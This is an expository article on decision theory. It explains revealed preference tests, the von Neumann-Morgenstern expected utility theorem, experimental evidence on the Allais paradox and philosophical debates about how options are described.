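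Choices from other menus could rule out a concave, rising utility function. Suppose she chooses (10, 0) when the only alternative is (6, 6), and also chooses (0, 10) over (6, 6) alone. A concave function that fits both choices would give their midpoint, (5, 5), at least as high a number as (6, 6). But (6, 6) has more of both goods, so the function can't be rising. Concavity can also become testable when prices depend on the quantity bought, for instance when each extra unit of a good costs more than the last. GARP still tests for a continuous, rising utility function in that case, as Dziewulski and colleagues explain, but a concave one may require more than GARP. If each extra unit costs less than the last, as with a bulk discount, GARP again guarantees a concave function. According to *To Infinity and Beyond* (2019), GARP still guarantees a utility function when there are infinitely many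 purchases, but not all the properties it guarantees for finite data.

A finite set of purchases can, however, rule out a smooth utility function. If a shopper buys (2, 2) both at prices (2, 1) and at prices (1, 2), a differentiable utility function would have to make the first good worth both twice as much and half as much as the second at that point. Her purchases satisfy GARP and the strong axiom, but every increasing utility function that fits them has a kink at (2, 2).

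### Choices from arbitrary menus

Most choices are not purchases from a budget, and there may be no natural sense in which one option contains more than another. Marcel Richter published a general test in 1966 that applies to these choices too. For each menu, an observer records the one or more options that the agent finds acceptable. We write *x* R *y* if *x* is acceptable on some menu that includes *y*, and *x* P *y* if, in addition, *y* is not acceptable on that menu. Richter's *congruence axiom*, which has the same form as GARP, forbids any sequence *x*₁ R *x*₂ R … R *x*ₖ with *x*ₖ P *x*₁.

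Dziewulski and colleagues report that choices satisfy this axiom if and only if some complete and transitive preference relation makes the acceptable options on each menu exactly the best ones. This holds for any kind of option and any collection of observed menus. If there are finitely many options, numbering the levels of the ranking from the bottom up gives a utility function, but if there are infinitely many, the ranking may be lexicographic and have no utility function.

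Constant utility passes Richter's test only if the agent finds every option on every menu acceptable. The test treats an unacceptable option as strictly worse than an acceptable one, so it doesn't have to assume that utility rises with consumption. But the observer also has to know whether an agent who took tea would have been equally happy with coffee.

The economist Amartya Sen studied two simpler conditions on how choices from a menu relate to choices from a larger one. The *contraction condition* (property α) requires that an option acceptable on a menu stays acceptable when others are removed. A customer violates it by taking only tea when the café has tea, coffee and water, but only coffee when the water has run out. The *expansion condition* (property β) requires that if two options are acceptable on a menu, either both or neither stay acceptable when more options are added.

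The expansion condition is needed because of ties. Suppose a customer finds tea and coffee equally acceptable, and coffee and water equally acceptable, but takes only tea when the choice is tea or water. On the full menu she accepts tea or coffee. Her choices satisfy the contraction condition, because both drinks remain acceptable on every smaller menu that includes them. But no utility function can represent her choices, because it would have to give all three drinks the same number and also give tea a higher number than water. The expansion condition rules these choices out, since coffee and water are both acceptable when they are the only options, but on the full menu coffee is acceptable and water is not.

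If the record covers every possible menu from a finite set of options, a ranking fits it exactly when both conditions hold. When only one option is acceptable on each menu, the contraction condition alone is enough. With three drinks, it requires the drink chosen from the full menu to be chosen from both pairs that contain it. That leaves three possible choices from the full menu and two from the remaining pair, which gives the six records counted earlier.

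When records are incomplete, choices can violate Richter's congruence axiom without violating either of Sen's conditions. Suppose an observer records only the three pairs, and the customer chooses tea over coffee, coffee over water and water over tea. Neither of Sen's conditions applies, because no menu on record contains another, but the congruence axiom still rules the pattern out.

### How many patterns a ranking excludes

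As options are added, the hypothesis that a utility function fits an agent's choices quickly comes to rule out most of the possible patterns of choice. Suppose an agent must pick one option from every pair. With *n* options there are *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, each with two possible answers, so the number of patterns is 2 raised to the number of pairs. Only *n*! = *n* × (*n* − 1) × … × 1 of these fit a ranking, because there are *n*! ways to order *n* options without ties, and any two of these orders disagree on at least one pair.

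| Options | Pairs | Possible patterns | Patterns that fit a ranking | Share that fits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 8 | 6 | 75% |
| 4 | 6 | 64 | 24 | 37.5% |
| 5 | 10 | 1,024 | 120 | 11.7% |
| 10 | 45 | about 35 trillion | 3,628,800 | about 1 in 9.7 million |

Someone who tossed a coin to choose between each of the 45 pairs of ten options would almost never produce a pattern that fits a utility function. Purchases can be a much weaker test. In a two-budget example in *The Empirical Content of Revealed Preference in High Dimensions* (Crawford and Tian, 2026), 40/49 of all possible pairs of purchases pass.

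All these counts assume that the observer identified the options before seeing the choices, and did so in the same way on every menu. The menu-dependent numbers described earlier would fit all 1,024 patterns in the five-option row. Sen himself later questioned whether an observer can judge the consistency of choices without knowing what the chooser is trying to achieve.

The same is true of purchases. Ann's two days conflict because her four units of the first good and two of the second count as the same bundle on both days. If the observer instead counts each day's goods as different goods, her purchases fit a utility function that is 2*a* + *b* on the first day and *a* + 2*b* on the second. This function weights each good by its price that day, so every bundle that uses up the day's budget ties for best. One could also say that her tastes changed overnight, and Echenique notes that sufficiently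 unstable preferences are compatible with any data.

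## What changes when the options are lotteries: the von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem

Shoppers like Ann and Beth know what they will get for their money. When chance affects the result of a choice, economists usually assume that the agent maximises expected utility. The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern needed this assumption for their theory of games, in which players may pick their moves at random. They published axioms that imply it, with the proof, in the 1947 edition of *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior*.

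### The four axioms

Suppose a café sells tickets that yield tea, coffee or water with stated probabilities. A guaranteed drink also counts as a lottery, with probability 1. The axioms concern an agent's preferences among all such lotteries, and L, M and N stand for any of them.

1. *Completeness*: of any two lotteries, at least one is at least as good as the other.
2. *Transitivity*: if L is at least as good as M, and M is at least as good as N, then L is at least as good as N.
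3. *Continuity*: if L is at least as good as M, and M is at least as good as N, then some mixture of L and N is exactly as good as M. A mixture yields L with probability *p* and N with probability 1 − *p*.
4. *Independence*: L is at least as good as M if and only if a mixture of L and N is at least as good as a mixture of M and N in the same proportions. This holds for every N and for all proportions that give L and M some weight.

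Completeness and transitivity are the conditions for a ranking, applied to lotteries instead of drinks. Continuity rules out outcomes so bad that no probability is small enough to make them worth risking. Suppose someone prefers $2 to $1 and $1 to death, but would not accept any risk of death, however small, for the extra dollar. Then no mixture of $2 and death is exactly as good as $1. (People who describe themselves this way may still cross a busy road to save a dollar.)

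Suppose a customer prefers a ticket for coffee to a ticket that gives her an even chance of tea or water. The café then warns her that nine times in ten it will have only water, whichever ticket she holds. She now has to choose between a 10% chance of coffee and a 5% chance of tea, with water otherwise. Independence requires her to still prefer the coffee ticket. The argument for the axiom is that if the café has only water, her ticket makes no difference, and if it has all three drinks, she faces the same choice as before. This reasoning would fail for things she consumes together, since she might prefer jam to ham only when there is no cheese. But a lottery yields only one of its outcomes, so she never consumes them together.

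The theory also treats a lottery whose prizes include other lottery tickets as equivalent to a single lottery with the same final probabilities. For example, a fair coin toss between water and a ticket with a 60% chance of tea and a 40% chance of water counts as a 30% chance of tea and a 70% chance of water.

The theorem covers lotteries with finitely many possible outcomes. An agent's preferences between them meet all four axioms if and only if some function *u* gives each outcome a number such that the agent considers lottery L at least as good as lottery M exactly when L's expected utility is at least as high as M's.

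### Finding the numbers with gambles

The proof includes a method for finding the utilities. Suppose the customer likes tea most, water least, and coffee somewhere in between. Tea gets utility 1 and water gets 0. She then chooses between coffee for certain and a ticket that yields tea with probability *p* and water otherwise. If *p* is near 0 she takes the coffee, and if it is near 1 she takes the ticket. Continuity guarantees that she is indifferent at some *p*, and this *p* is coffee's utility. If she is indifferent when the chance of tea is 30%, then *u*(coffee) = 0.3.

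There is only one such *p*, because independence implies that she always prefers a higher chance of tea. For example, we can match a ticket with a 50% chance of tea to one with a 30% chance so that both yield tea 30% of the time and both yield water 50% of the time. In the remaining 20%, the first ticket yields tea and the second yields water. She prefers tea, so she prefers the first ticket.

A lottery over all three drinks might give a 20% chance of tea, a 50% chance of coffee and a 30% chance of water. Coffee is as good as a 30% chance of tea and otherwise water, so by independence we can replace the coffee with that gamble without making the lottery better or worse. Only tea and water remain, and the chance of tea is 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.35. The expected utility of the original lottery is 0.2 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0, which is also 0.35. In the same way, every lottery's expected utility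 equals the chance of tea in an equally good lottery over tea and water. Since a higher chance of tea is better, the customer always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility.

The converse, that anyone who ranks lotteries by expected utility meets the axioms, is easier to prove. Expected utilities are numbers, so any two can be compared and their order is transitive. A weighted average of a high number and a low one can take any value in between, which gives continuity. Mixing both L and M with N in the same proportions multiplies the difference between their expected utilities by a positive number, so it cannot reverse the preference.

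### What an expectation adds to an order

The numbers (0, 0.3, 1) and (0, 0.9, 1) for water, coffee and tea rank the three drinks alike, so they are interchangeable as ordinary utility functions. But they imply different choices when gambles are involved. An even chance of tea or water has an expected utility of 0.5 in both cases, so the customer prefers the gamble to coffee if coffee's number is 0.3, and prefers coffee if it is 0.9.

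Expected utility therefore has more empirical content than a ranking of the drinks. If we know coffee's number is 0.3, we can work out her preference between any two lotteries over the three drinks. For example, she must be indifferent between a 50% chance of coffee and a 15% chance of tea, with water otherwise in both cases. If she strictly prefers either lottery, no expected utility function over the three drinks fits her preferences.

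Bonanno (2015) organises a game theory textbook around the same distinction. In games with *ordinal* payoffs, players only rank the possible results. In games with *cardinal* payoffs, they also consistently rank lotteries over those results, which matters once players choose their moves at random.

### Uniqueness up to scale and zero point

The choice of 0 for water and 1 for tea was arbitrary. Multiplying the utilities (0, 0.3, 1) by 10 and adding 5 gives (5, 8, 15). An even chance of tea or water now has an expected utility of 10, still higher than coffee's 8. In general, we can multiply all the utilities by the same positive number and add the same constant to each without changing which lottery has the higher expected utility.

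No other change is possible. The customer is indifferent between coffee and a 30% chance of tea, so coffee's number must always lie 30% of the way from water's number to tea's. Celsius and Fahrenheit are related in the same way. They have different units and zero points, but a temperature 30% of the way from freezing to boiling on one scale is also 30% of the way on the other.

This uniqueness holds only if we require the numbers assigned to lotteries to be expected utilities. Suppose we square the expected utility of every lottery. The original values all lie between 0 and 1, so squaring preserves their order, and the squares represent the same preferences. Coffee's number is now 0.09, and the number for an even chance of tea or water is 0.25. But the average of tea's number and water's number is still 0.5, so the new numbers are not expected utilities. We prefer 0.3 to 0.09 as coffee's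 number because the original scale lets us calculate a lottery's number by averaging, not because 0.3 represents the customer's preferences more accurately.

### What the numbers do not measure

Von Neumann and Morgenstern wrote that they had practically defined utility as "that thing for which the calculus of mathematical expectations is legitimate". This is a weaker claim than the old idea that utility measures satisfaction, which the theorem seemed to some economists to revive.

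Von Neumann and Morgenstern's utility numbers summarise preferences between gambles, and they need not agree with utility in the older sense, which was a measure of satisfaction. Moscati and Zappia (2024), in *Between Worlds*, credit Daniel Ellsberg with being the first to clarify this new sense, in his 1954 article *Classic and Current Notions of "Measurable Utility"*. William Baumol, who had criticised the new index in 1951, made a similar point in the title of a 1958 article, *The Cardinal Utility Which Is Ordinal*.

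Coffee's number can reflect the customer's attitude to risk as well as how much she likes coffee. A number of 0.3 therefore doesn't show that she gets 30% as much pleasure from coffee as from tea, or that going from coffee to tea feels more than twice as great an improvement as going from water to coffee. She might like coffee almost as much as tea but enjoy taking chances so much that she values a 30% chance of tea, with water otherwise, as highly as a certain coffee. Another customer with the same feelings about the drinks might dislike uncertainty and give coffee the number 0.9. Von Neumann and Morgenstern acknowledged that their theory could not treat the pleasure of gambling as a separate quantity.

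The same ambiguity arises with money. If someone prefers $40 for certain to an even chance of $100 or nothing, her utility for $40 is above the midpoint of her utilities for nothing and $100. The utility function is the same whether she cares less about each additional dollar or dislikes risk itself.

The numbers cannot be compared between people either, because each person's scale has its own arbitrary unit and zero point. A customer whose number for coffee is 0.9 does not necessarily like coffee more than one whose number is 0.3.

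### The Allais choices

In 1953 the French economist Maurice Allais described two choices to which many people give a pair of answers that seems reasonable but violates independence. We can present each option as a draw from 100 numbered tickets, with prizes in millions of francs.

| Option | Tickets 1–89 | Tickets 90–99 | Ticket 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| B | 100 | 500 | 0 |
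| C | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| D | 0 | 500 | 0 |

In the first choice, between A and B, many people take A, which makes them rich for certain. In the second, between C and D, they will probably win nothing either way. A 10% chance of winning seems much like an 11% chance, so many of those who took A now take D for its larger prize.

No expected utility function over money fits both choices. If A is better than B, then

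*u*(100) > 0.89*u*(100) + 0.1*u*(500) + 0.01*u*(0).

Subtracting 0.89*u*(100) from both sides gives

0.11*u*(100) > 0.1*u*(500) + 0.01*u*(0).

If D is better than C, then

0.1*u*(500) + 0.9*u*(0) > 0.11*u*(100) + 0.89*u*(0).

Subtracting 0.89*u*(0) from both sides gives

0.1*u*(500) + 0.01*u*(0) > 0.11*u*(100),

which contradicts the inequality from the first choice.

The contradiction arises whatever numbers *u* assigns to the three prizes, so it does not depend on how much the person values money or how cautious she is. To avoid it, an observer would have to describe the outcomes differently, for instance by counting regret at losing a sure fortune as part of what ticket 100 yields under B.

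The table also shows why independence fails. Tickets 1–89 yield the same prize under A as under B, and the same prize under C as under D. On the other 11 tickets, A matches C and B matches D. So by independence, anyone who prefers A to B must prefer C to D.

An ordinary ranking of the four lotteries can fit the choices. If A gets 4, B gets 3, D gets 2 and C gets 1, the chosen lottery has the higher number each time. An ordinary utility function can fit any of the four possible pairs of answers, because no lottery is on both menus. Expected utility rules out two of them, A with D and B with C, unless the person is indifferent. According to Dembo, Kariv and colleagues (2021), Allais's critique led to theories that relax independence but still assume that people rank the lotteries.

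### How often people make the Allais choices

Blavatskyy, Ortmann and Panchenko (2022), in *On the Experimental Robustness of the Allais Paradox*, re-analysed 81 experiments from 29 studies and concluded that the paradox is "a fragile empirical finding". Their companion paper, *How common is the common-ratio effect?* (2022), gives a breakdown. The pattern of A with D was significantly more common than B with C in 38 of the 81 experiments and significantly less common in 16, with no systematic difference in the other 27.

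Results vary with the size of the prizes, whether people can really win them, and how the experimenter describes the options. John Conlisk (1989) offered hypothetical prizes in the millions in two formats and ran a pilot with small real prizes. Huck and Müller (2012) tested a representative sample of the Dutch population. Baillon and colleagues (2016) used small real prizes and different probabilities. The figures below come from a manuscript version of Blavatskyy and colleagues' re-analysis, which converts the top prizes to 2010 dollars.

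| Experiment | People | Top prize | Fits expected utility | A with D | B with C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conlisk, standard format | 236 | $8.8 million, hypothetical | 49.6% | 43.6% | 6.8% |
| Conlisk, three-step format | 212 | $8.8 million, hypothetical | 72.2% | 10.8% | 17.0% |
| Conlisk, pilot | 49 | $44, real | 89.8% | 4.1% | 6.1% |
| Huck and Müller, large prizes | 401 | $5.7 million, hypothetical | 50.6% | 33.9% | 15.5% |
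| Huck and Müller, small prizes | 524 | $28, real | 74.4% | 18.5% | 7.1% |
| Baillon and colleagues, fourth version | 155 | $23, real | 40.6% | 3.2% | 56.2% |

People who tossed a coin for each answer would fit expected utility half the time, so the 49.6% in Conlisk's standard format does not support the theory. They would also produce the two violations equally often, but in that format people chose A with D more than six times as often as B with C.

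Conlisk's three-step format kept the same prizes and overall probabilities, but described the options as lotteries that take place in stages. These descriptions are equivalent in von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory, so the difference in choices between the two formats is hard to reconcile with it. Blavatskyy and colleagues estimate that, across all the experiments and allowing for other differences in design, presenting options as simple lists of probabilities raises the share of people who choose A with D by 13.5 percentage points.

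The reversal in the experiment by Baillon and colleagues is probably due to the probabilities they used. Allais made B from A by taking 11 percentage points from the chance of the middle prize, adding 10 to the chance of the top prize and only 1 to the chance of winning nothing. Baillon and colleagues added 20 to the chance of the top prize and 25 to the chance of winning nothing. Blavatskyy and colleagues find that people are more likely to choose B with C when the points are split more evenly between the top prize and nothing.

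Choosing B with C violates independence just as much as choosing A with D. So although Allais's pattern does not appear reliably, 54 of the 81 experiments found a systematic violation in one direction or the other. An experiment can find a systematic violation even when few of its participants violate the theory. In one of Huck and Müller's laboratory groups, only 4 of 79 students did, but all four chose A with D, and the difference was still statistically significant.

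### Preferences or mistakes

Allais's paper also contained the *common-ratio effect*, which Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky later illustrated with smaller sums. Offered either $3,000 for certain or an 80% chance of $4,000, people take the certain money. But offered either a 25% chance of $3,000 or a 20% chance of $4,000, they choose the chance of $4,000. The chances of winning each prize in the second pair are a quarter of those in the first, so an expected utility maximiser would make the same choice both times. Blavatskyy and colleagues collected 143 versions of this experiment, with 14,909 pairs of answers. The standard effect appeared in 85 versions, the reverse in 15 and neither in 43.

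Mistakes could produce the effect even if everyone maximised expected utility. Suppose someone's utilities for $4,000, $3,000 and nothing are 1, 0.84 and 0. In the first choice, the expected utilities are 0.84 and 0.8. In the second, they are 0.21 and 0.2, which are closer together, so she is more likely to choose the wrong option. If she makes a mistake 10% of the time in the first choice and 30% of the time in the second, she shows the standard pattern 27% of the time (0.9 × 0.3) and the reverse only 7% of the time (0.1 × 0.7).

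McGranaghan, Nielsen and colleagues (2024), in *Distinguishing Common Ratio Preferences from Common Ratio Effects Using Paired Valuation Tasks*, tried to separate preferences from such mistakes. In a paired valuation, a participant states the prize that would make the two options in each pair equally good. An expected utility maximiser should give the same answer for both pairs, apart from random error. They found no evidence of a systematic common-ratio preference among 900 online participants.

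Echenique and Tserenjigmid (2026) reply in *Robust Testing Of the Allais Paradox By Paired Choices vs. Paired Valuations* that valuation tests are themselves biased. They apply what they call a strong test to existing data and find that the common-ratio effect "remains highly prevalent".

In Allais's example, the difference in expected utility between A and B is the same as the difference between C and D, so the argument about close options does not directly apply. If mistakes depended only on this difference, they would produce A with D as often as B with C. Mistakes could still explain the imbalance if one of the two choices is harder for some other reason.

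If the violations do reflect preferences, it is not clear what should replace expected utility. In *Connecting Common Ratio and Common Consequence Preferences*, McGranaghan, Nielsen and colleagues (2026) tested both of Allais's effects with many combinations of prizes and probabilities. They found regularities that no prominent alternative theory could explain, and proposed a new theory.

### How the theorem differs from revealed preference theory

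Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem starts from preferences between all possible lotteries, including ones that nobody will ever offer, whereas revealed preference theory starts from a finite record of choices.

| | Revealed preference theory | Von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem |
|---|---|---|
| What the observer has | Finitely many menus and the choices made from them | A preference between every two lotteries, including hypothetical ones |
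| What the theory assumes | The same description of options on every menu and, for purchases, utility that rises with consumption | Known outcomes, and lotteries that differ only in their final probabilities |
| What it rules out | Circles of choices with at least one strict step | Incomplete or circular preferences, and violations of continuity or independence |
| How unique the utility function is | Many functions fit, and they may rank unchosen options differently | Unique except for its scale and zero point |
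| Where probabilities come from | None needed | Stated in the description of each lottery |

An observer can still test expected utility with a few actual choices, and two are enough in Allais's case. But a finite record of choices usually leaves the numbers uncertain. If the café customer takes a 40% chance of tea over coffee, and coffee over a 20% chance of tea, coffee's number could be anything from 0.2 to 0.4. To find the exact number, the observer would need to know what chance of tea makes her indifferent between that chance and coffee.

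Completeness also means different things in the two theories. A customer who has to take one of two drinks will always choose one, even if she neither prefers one nor is indifferent between them. Von Neumann and Morgenstern require her to have a preference or be indifferent. Whether every agent must meet that requirement is a separate dispute.

### Savage's theorem

Outside casinos and laboratories, people rarely know the probabilities. In *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), Leonard Savage replaced lotteries with acts, whose outcomes depend on uncertain events. Carrying an umbrella, for example, has one outcome if it rains and another if it stays dry. Savage proved that if an agent's preferences between acts satisfy seven postulates, there is exactly one way to assign probabilities to events such that the agent maximises expected utility. The probabilities come from the preferences, so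 for someone who would rather win $100 if it rains than if it stays dry, the probability of rain must be more than a half. The theorem does not settle whether these probabilities are the agent's real beliefs. One of the postulates, the *sure-thing principle*, plays a similar role to independence. It requires that a preference between two acts not depend on what they yield in events where both yield the same. As Fishburn notes in a review, Savage's proof also uses von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory.

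Savage's postulates also rule out some common choices. Ellsberg imagined an urn with 30 red balls and 60 others that are black or yellow in unknown proportions. As Moscati and Zappia describe, he found that people most often preferred to bet $100 on red rather than on black, but preferred to bet on "black or yellow" rather than on "red or yellow". The first preference requires red to be more probable than black. Since yellow wins in both bets of the second pair, the second preference requires the opposite, so no assignment of probabilities fits both. Ellsberg tried these bets on leading decision theorists around 1960, and reported that some of them, including Savage, violated the postulates and stood by their choices.

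## How the options are described decides whether the axioms can fail

Allais's choices no longer violate independence if winning nothing after turning down a guaranteed fortune counts as a different outcome from winning nothing when that was always likely.

The *individuation of options* is the decision about which differences make two options distinct. It creates a dilemma for anyone testing the axioms. Reasonable choices break the axioms if options are described coarsely, ignoring most differences, but no choices can break them if the description is fine enough, because the same option never appears twice.

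### Reasonable choices that break the axioms

Sen (1993), in *Internal Consistency of Choice*, argues that an observer cannot tell whether choices are consistent without referring to something outside them, such as the chooser's objectives, values or norms. Bossert and Suzumura (2008), in *External Norms and Rationality of Choice*, discuss one of his examples. A dinner guest can take the last apple in the fruit basket or have nothing, and she takes nothing because she wants to behave decently. If the basket had held two apples, she would have taken one. Together, these choices violate the contraction condition, which requires that an apple she takes from the larger menu still be acceptable when the other apple is gone.

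The conflict disappears if taking the last apple counts as a different option from taking an apple and leaving another. Both choices then fit a utility of 2 for taking an apple and leaving another, 1 for taking nothing, and 0 for taking the last apple.

Another of Sen's guests accepts a distant acquaintance's invitation to tea, but would stay home if the acquaintance offered a choice of tea or cocaine. She learns something about the house from the menu. Suppose her utility is 2 for tea in a house without cocaine, 1 for staying home, 0 for tea in a house with cocaine, and less than 0 for the cocaine itself. If the acquaintance mentions only tea, she goes as long as she thinks the house is more likely than not to be free of cocaine, because her expected utility is then above 1. If the acquaintance also offers cocaine, she knows it is in the house and stays home. Bossert and Suzumura explain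 the case similarly, using sets of possible outcomes instead of probabilities.

The philosopher John Broome gave a third example in *Weighing Goods* (1991), which Mamou examines in detail in *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory* (2018). Maurice prefers staying home to visiting Rome, visiting Rome to mountaineering, and mountaineering to staying home. He explains that staying home when he could have gone mountaineering would make him look like a coward.

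| Menu | Coarse description of his choice | Finer description of his choice |
|---|---|---|
| Home or Rome | Home over Rome | Home without cowardice over Rome |
| Rome or mountains | Rome over mountains | Rome over mountains |
| Mountains or home | Mountains over home | Mountains over home out of cowardice |

The preferences between the coarsely described options form a cycle, so no utility function can represent them. When the options are described more finely, the preferences form a ranking from home without cowardice at the top to home out of cowardice at the bottom, which the utilities 4, 3, 2 and 1 represent.

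The Allais chooser can make a similar reply. Mongin (2019), in *The Allais paradox*, emphasises that Allais was concerned with "the rational man" and not the "real man", so Allais meant his example as more than a report of common mistakes. Baccelli and Mongin (2021), in *Can Redescriptions of Outcomes Salvage the Axioms of Decision Theory?*, examine a redescription in which ticket 100 yields "0 with regret" under B and "0 without regret" under D. A variant replaces regret with disappointment.

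Suppose the chooser's utility is 0 for nothing, 1 for 100 million francs and 1.2 for 500 million. D then has an expected utility of 0.12, higher than C's 0.11. A has an expected utility of 1, and B has 1.01 minus a hundredth of the utility she would lose through disappointment. She therefore prefers A to B if the disappointment would lower her utility by more than 1, which means it has to be worse than the loss of the 100 million francs itself.

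Baccelli and Mongin object that this kind of redescription is incomplete. Someone who took A and drew ticket 95 would have won 500 million under B, and might regret that too. If that regret lowers utility by 0.2, A's expected utility falls to 0.98, and the disappointment under B now has to reduce it by more than 3. They also tried to replace the informal story with existing theories of regret and disappointment, and found that the result could preserve the axiom or produce Allais's choices, but not both.

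### When every difference counts

Nothing so far stops an observer from drawing a new distinction whenever a violation appears. In the earlier example, an agent chooses from every pair of ten options, and hardly any of the possible patterns of choice fit a ranking. But the observer could count tea offered with coffee and tea offered with water as different options, and do the same for all the others. The ten options then become 90, each of which appears on only one menu. Every pattern now fits a utility function, for the same reason that menu-dependent numbers fit every pattern. Shah's function for the twitching robot uses an even finer description, in which every history is a different outcome.

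The axioms then hold *vacuously*, meaning that the situations they cover never arise. The contraction condition, for example, applies only when one menu contains another, so menus with no options in common can't violate it. Baccelli and Mongin quote Howard Raiffa's 1968 complaint that under such descriptions "no longer is zero the same as zero". They add that a vacuous axiom doesn't explain Maurice's puzzling choice of mountaineering over staying home, because it would equally have allowed the opposite choice.

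Broome calls this the emptiness problem, and in *Can a Humean be moderate?* (1993) he uses it against a view of rationality he associates with David Hume. A moderate Humean thinks that no single preference is irrational but that some combinations are, such as circular ones. An extreme Humean accepts any combination. Broome argues that if people may distinguish outcomes however they like, banning circular preferences does not limit their *practical* preferences, the ones between options they could actually face. The moderate Humean then has to allow any pattern of practical preferences, as the extreme Humean does.

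### Why behaviour alone cannot reveal a circle

The philosopher James Dreier defended the moderate view in a 1996 article, *Rational Preference*. His position implies that behaviour alone can never show that someone's preferences are circular. Applied to Maurice, the argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Maurice's preferences are circular only if the staying home that he prefers to Rome is the same option as the staying home that he rejects for the mountains.
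2. The two differ in at least one respect, because he turns down Rome in one case and the mountains in the other.
3. Whether this makes them different options depends on whether Maurice cares about the difference.
4. Maurice could make the same three choices whether he cares about it or not.
5. Therefore his choices cannot show that his preferences are circular.

The second premise holds for every cycle of pairwise choices, because each option appears on two menus, with a different alternative on each. Restoring a saved copy of a software agent before each choice would remove differences in time and memory, but the alternatives would still differ.

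The fourth premise doesn't rule out that Maurice is irrational, since he may not have noticed that his preferences go in a circle. Dreier warns, in a passage Baccelli and Mongin quote, that an apparent violation we could explain by some unusual preference "might be a real violation", because the agent might not have that preference.

The third premise is the easiest to dispute. Broome would ask whether it is rational to care about the difference, and an economist might count the two as the same option whatever Maurice thinks.

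### Preferences between options that nobody could offer

Under the finer description, Maurice has four options, which make six pairs. His actual choices cover three of them. Completeness requires him to have a preference or be indifferent in the other three as well, and transitivity determines what he must prefer:

- staying home without cowardice to going mountaineering
- visiting Rome to staying home out of cowardice
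- staying home without cowardice to staying home out of cowardice

Nobody could offer Maurice any of these choices. If mountaineering is an option, for example, staying home means turning it down, so he can't choose between mountaineering and staying home with Rome as the only alternative. The axioms still constrain his preferences, but he could violate the new constraints only in choices he imagines.

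The number of such pairs grows quickly. The 90 labelled options make 4,005 pairs, but an experimenter could offer only the original 45. The other 3,960 are a problem for anyone who thinks that preferences are only patterns in choices, because nobody can make a choice from these pairs. Osborne and Rubinstein avoid the problem by allowing preferences between options that nobody will ever choose.

### Broome's rule

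Broome proposed counting two outcomes as different exactly when some difference between them would make it rational to prefer one to the other. If it is rational to mind looking like a coward, Maurice has four options and his preferences are transitive. Otherwise, the two ways of staying home count as one option and his preferences are circular. Broome also suggested keeping the two outcomes separate but requiring Maurice to be indifferent between them when the difference gives him no reason to prefer one. Maurice isn't indifferent, so the conclusion about his rationality is the same.

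Either version prevents trivial redescriptions. A café customer with circular preferences couldn't defend them by saying that her tea was offered against a different alternative each time, unless that gave her a reason to value the tea differently. But the observer now needs to know what it is rational to care about, which no record of choices can show. Humeans also can't accept the rule, because it implies that some preferences are irrational on their own.

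Baccelli and Mongin point out that "rational" could mean two things here. If a preference is rational whenever it coheres with the agent's other attitudes, a wish to be polite is enough to make the last apple a separate option. If a preference also has to be justified, we must ask whether politeness was appropriate at that dinner, and perhaps what justifies politeness at all. They also agree with Dreier that a reason the guest could have had may not be the one she had.

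The philosopher Schwarz raises a different objection in *Baccelli and Mongin (and others) on redescribing the outcomes*. Suppose rationality requires indifference between two outcomes, but someone wants one of them more and pays to get it. Under Broome's rule the two have the same utility, so her payment violates expected utility theory. Schwarz thinks this misplaces the fault, because her desire is irrational but she did what she should have done given her desires.

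### Asking the agent

Dreier would ask Maurice whether his reason for preferring mountaineering to staying home is that he cares about what he would turn down by staying. If that isn't his reason, his preferences are irrational. In Mamou's reconstruction of the test, Maurice imagines one of the impossible choices, in which one option is mountaineering and the other is staying home when Rome was the only alternative. If he prefers to stay home, his original preferences are rational.

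Mamou gives two counterexamples. Mauricette makes the same three choices as Maurice, but she gets homesick in Rome when she could have stayed home. She has no special feelings about turning down the mountains, so as far as anyone knows she prefers mountaineering to staying home whatever the alternative. She therefore fails the test, although her preferences seem as reasonable as Maurice's. Alanis is like Mauricette, except that her relief at avoiding homesickness in Rome is greater than her love of skiing. She therefore passes, even though her circular preferences come from her attitude to Rome, and the test was meant to detect an attitude to turning down the mountains.

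Dreier could extend the test to all the impossible choices, but people would then have to work through a long list of imaginary comparisons before they could claim to be rational. Mamou finds this implausible.

Baccelli and Mongin prefer a different rule from Broome's, based on the agent's actual preferences, but they doubt that an observer can apply it outside simple cases. Sen's guest is a simple case, because she could easily explain why she left the last apple. An Allais chooser might say that she would have regretted choosing B, but that wouldn't show that she counts winning nothing on ticket 100 as two different outcomes. If asked whether she does, she might not understand the question.

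This approach replaces Broome's norms with facts about minds. The agent's answers settle how to describe her options only if they truthfully report what she cares about, even if we treat those answers as more behaviour. Thoma accepts a limited appeal to mental states in describing the options, but still interprets preferences in terms of behaviour (*In defence of revealed preference theory*, 2020).

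### Adding the norm to the theory

If Sen is right, nobody can judge the guest's consistency without knowing what she is trying to do. Leaving the last apple makes sense if she wants to be polite, but is a mistake if she cares only about eating fruit.

Bossert and Suzumura try to reconcile this with Richter's test for choices from arbitrary menus. They add a list of the options that a norm forbids on each menu, and require only that the agent's choice be best among the permitted options. For Sen's guest, the list forbids only the apple when it is the last one. Her decision to take nothing then reveals no preference against apples, because she was permitted nothing else. A ranking that puts taking an apple above taking nothing fits both of her choices, and an apple counts as the same option on both menus.

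This works only if the observer has independent evidence of the norm. Bossert and Suzumura allow any list of forbidden options that leaves at least one permitted option on every menu, although they don't claim that every such norm is desirable. An observer could therefore posit a norm that forbids everything except what the agent chose, and any record of choices would pass. Baccelli and Mongin note that even for the guest, the contraction condition holds only vacuously once we restrict it to permitted options.

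The rules of the dinner table are public, so an observer can learn them without asking the guest what she thinks. But to use them in the test, the observer has to assume she follows them.

### Fixing the description in advance

Economists usually decide what counts as an option before they look at the choices. In a study of purchases, for example, four units of a good count as the same option whatever the shopper was thinking when she bought them. The axioms can then fail, and testing them requires no theory of rational preference and no access to anyone's thoughts. But a failure shows only that no utility function over those options fits. The shopper may still have been pursuing a coherent goal that involves something the description leaves out.

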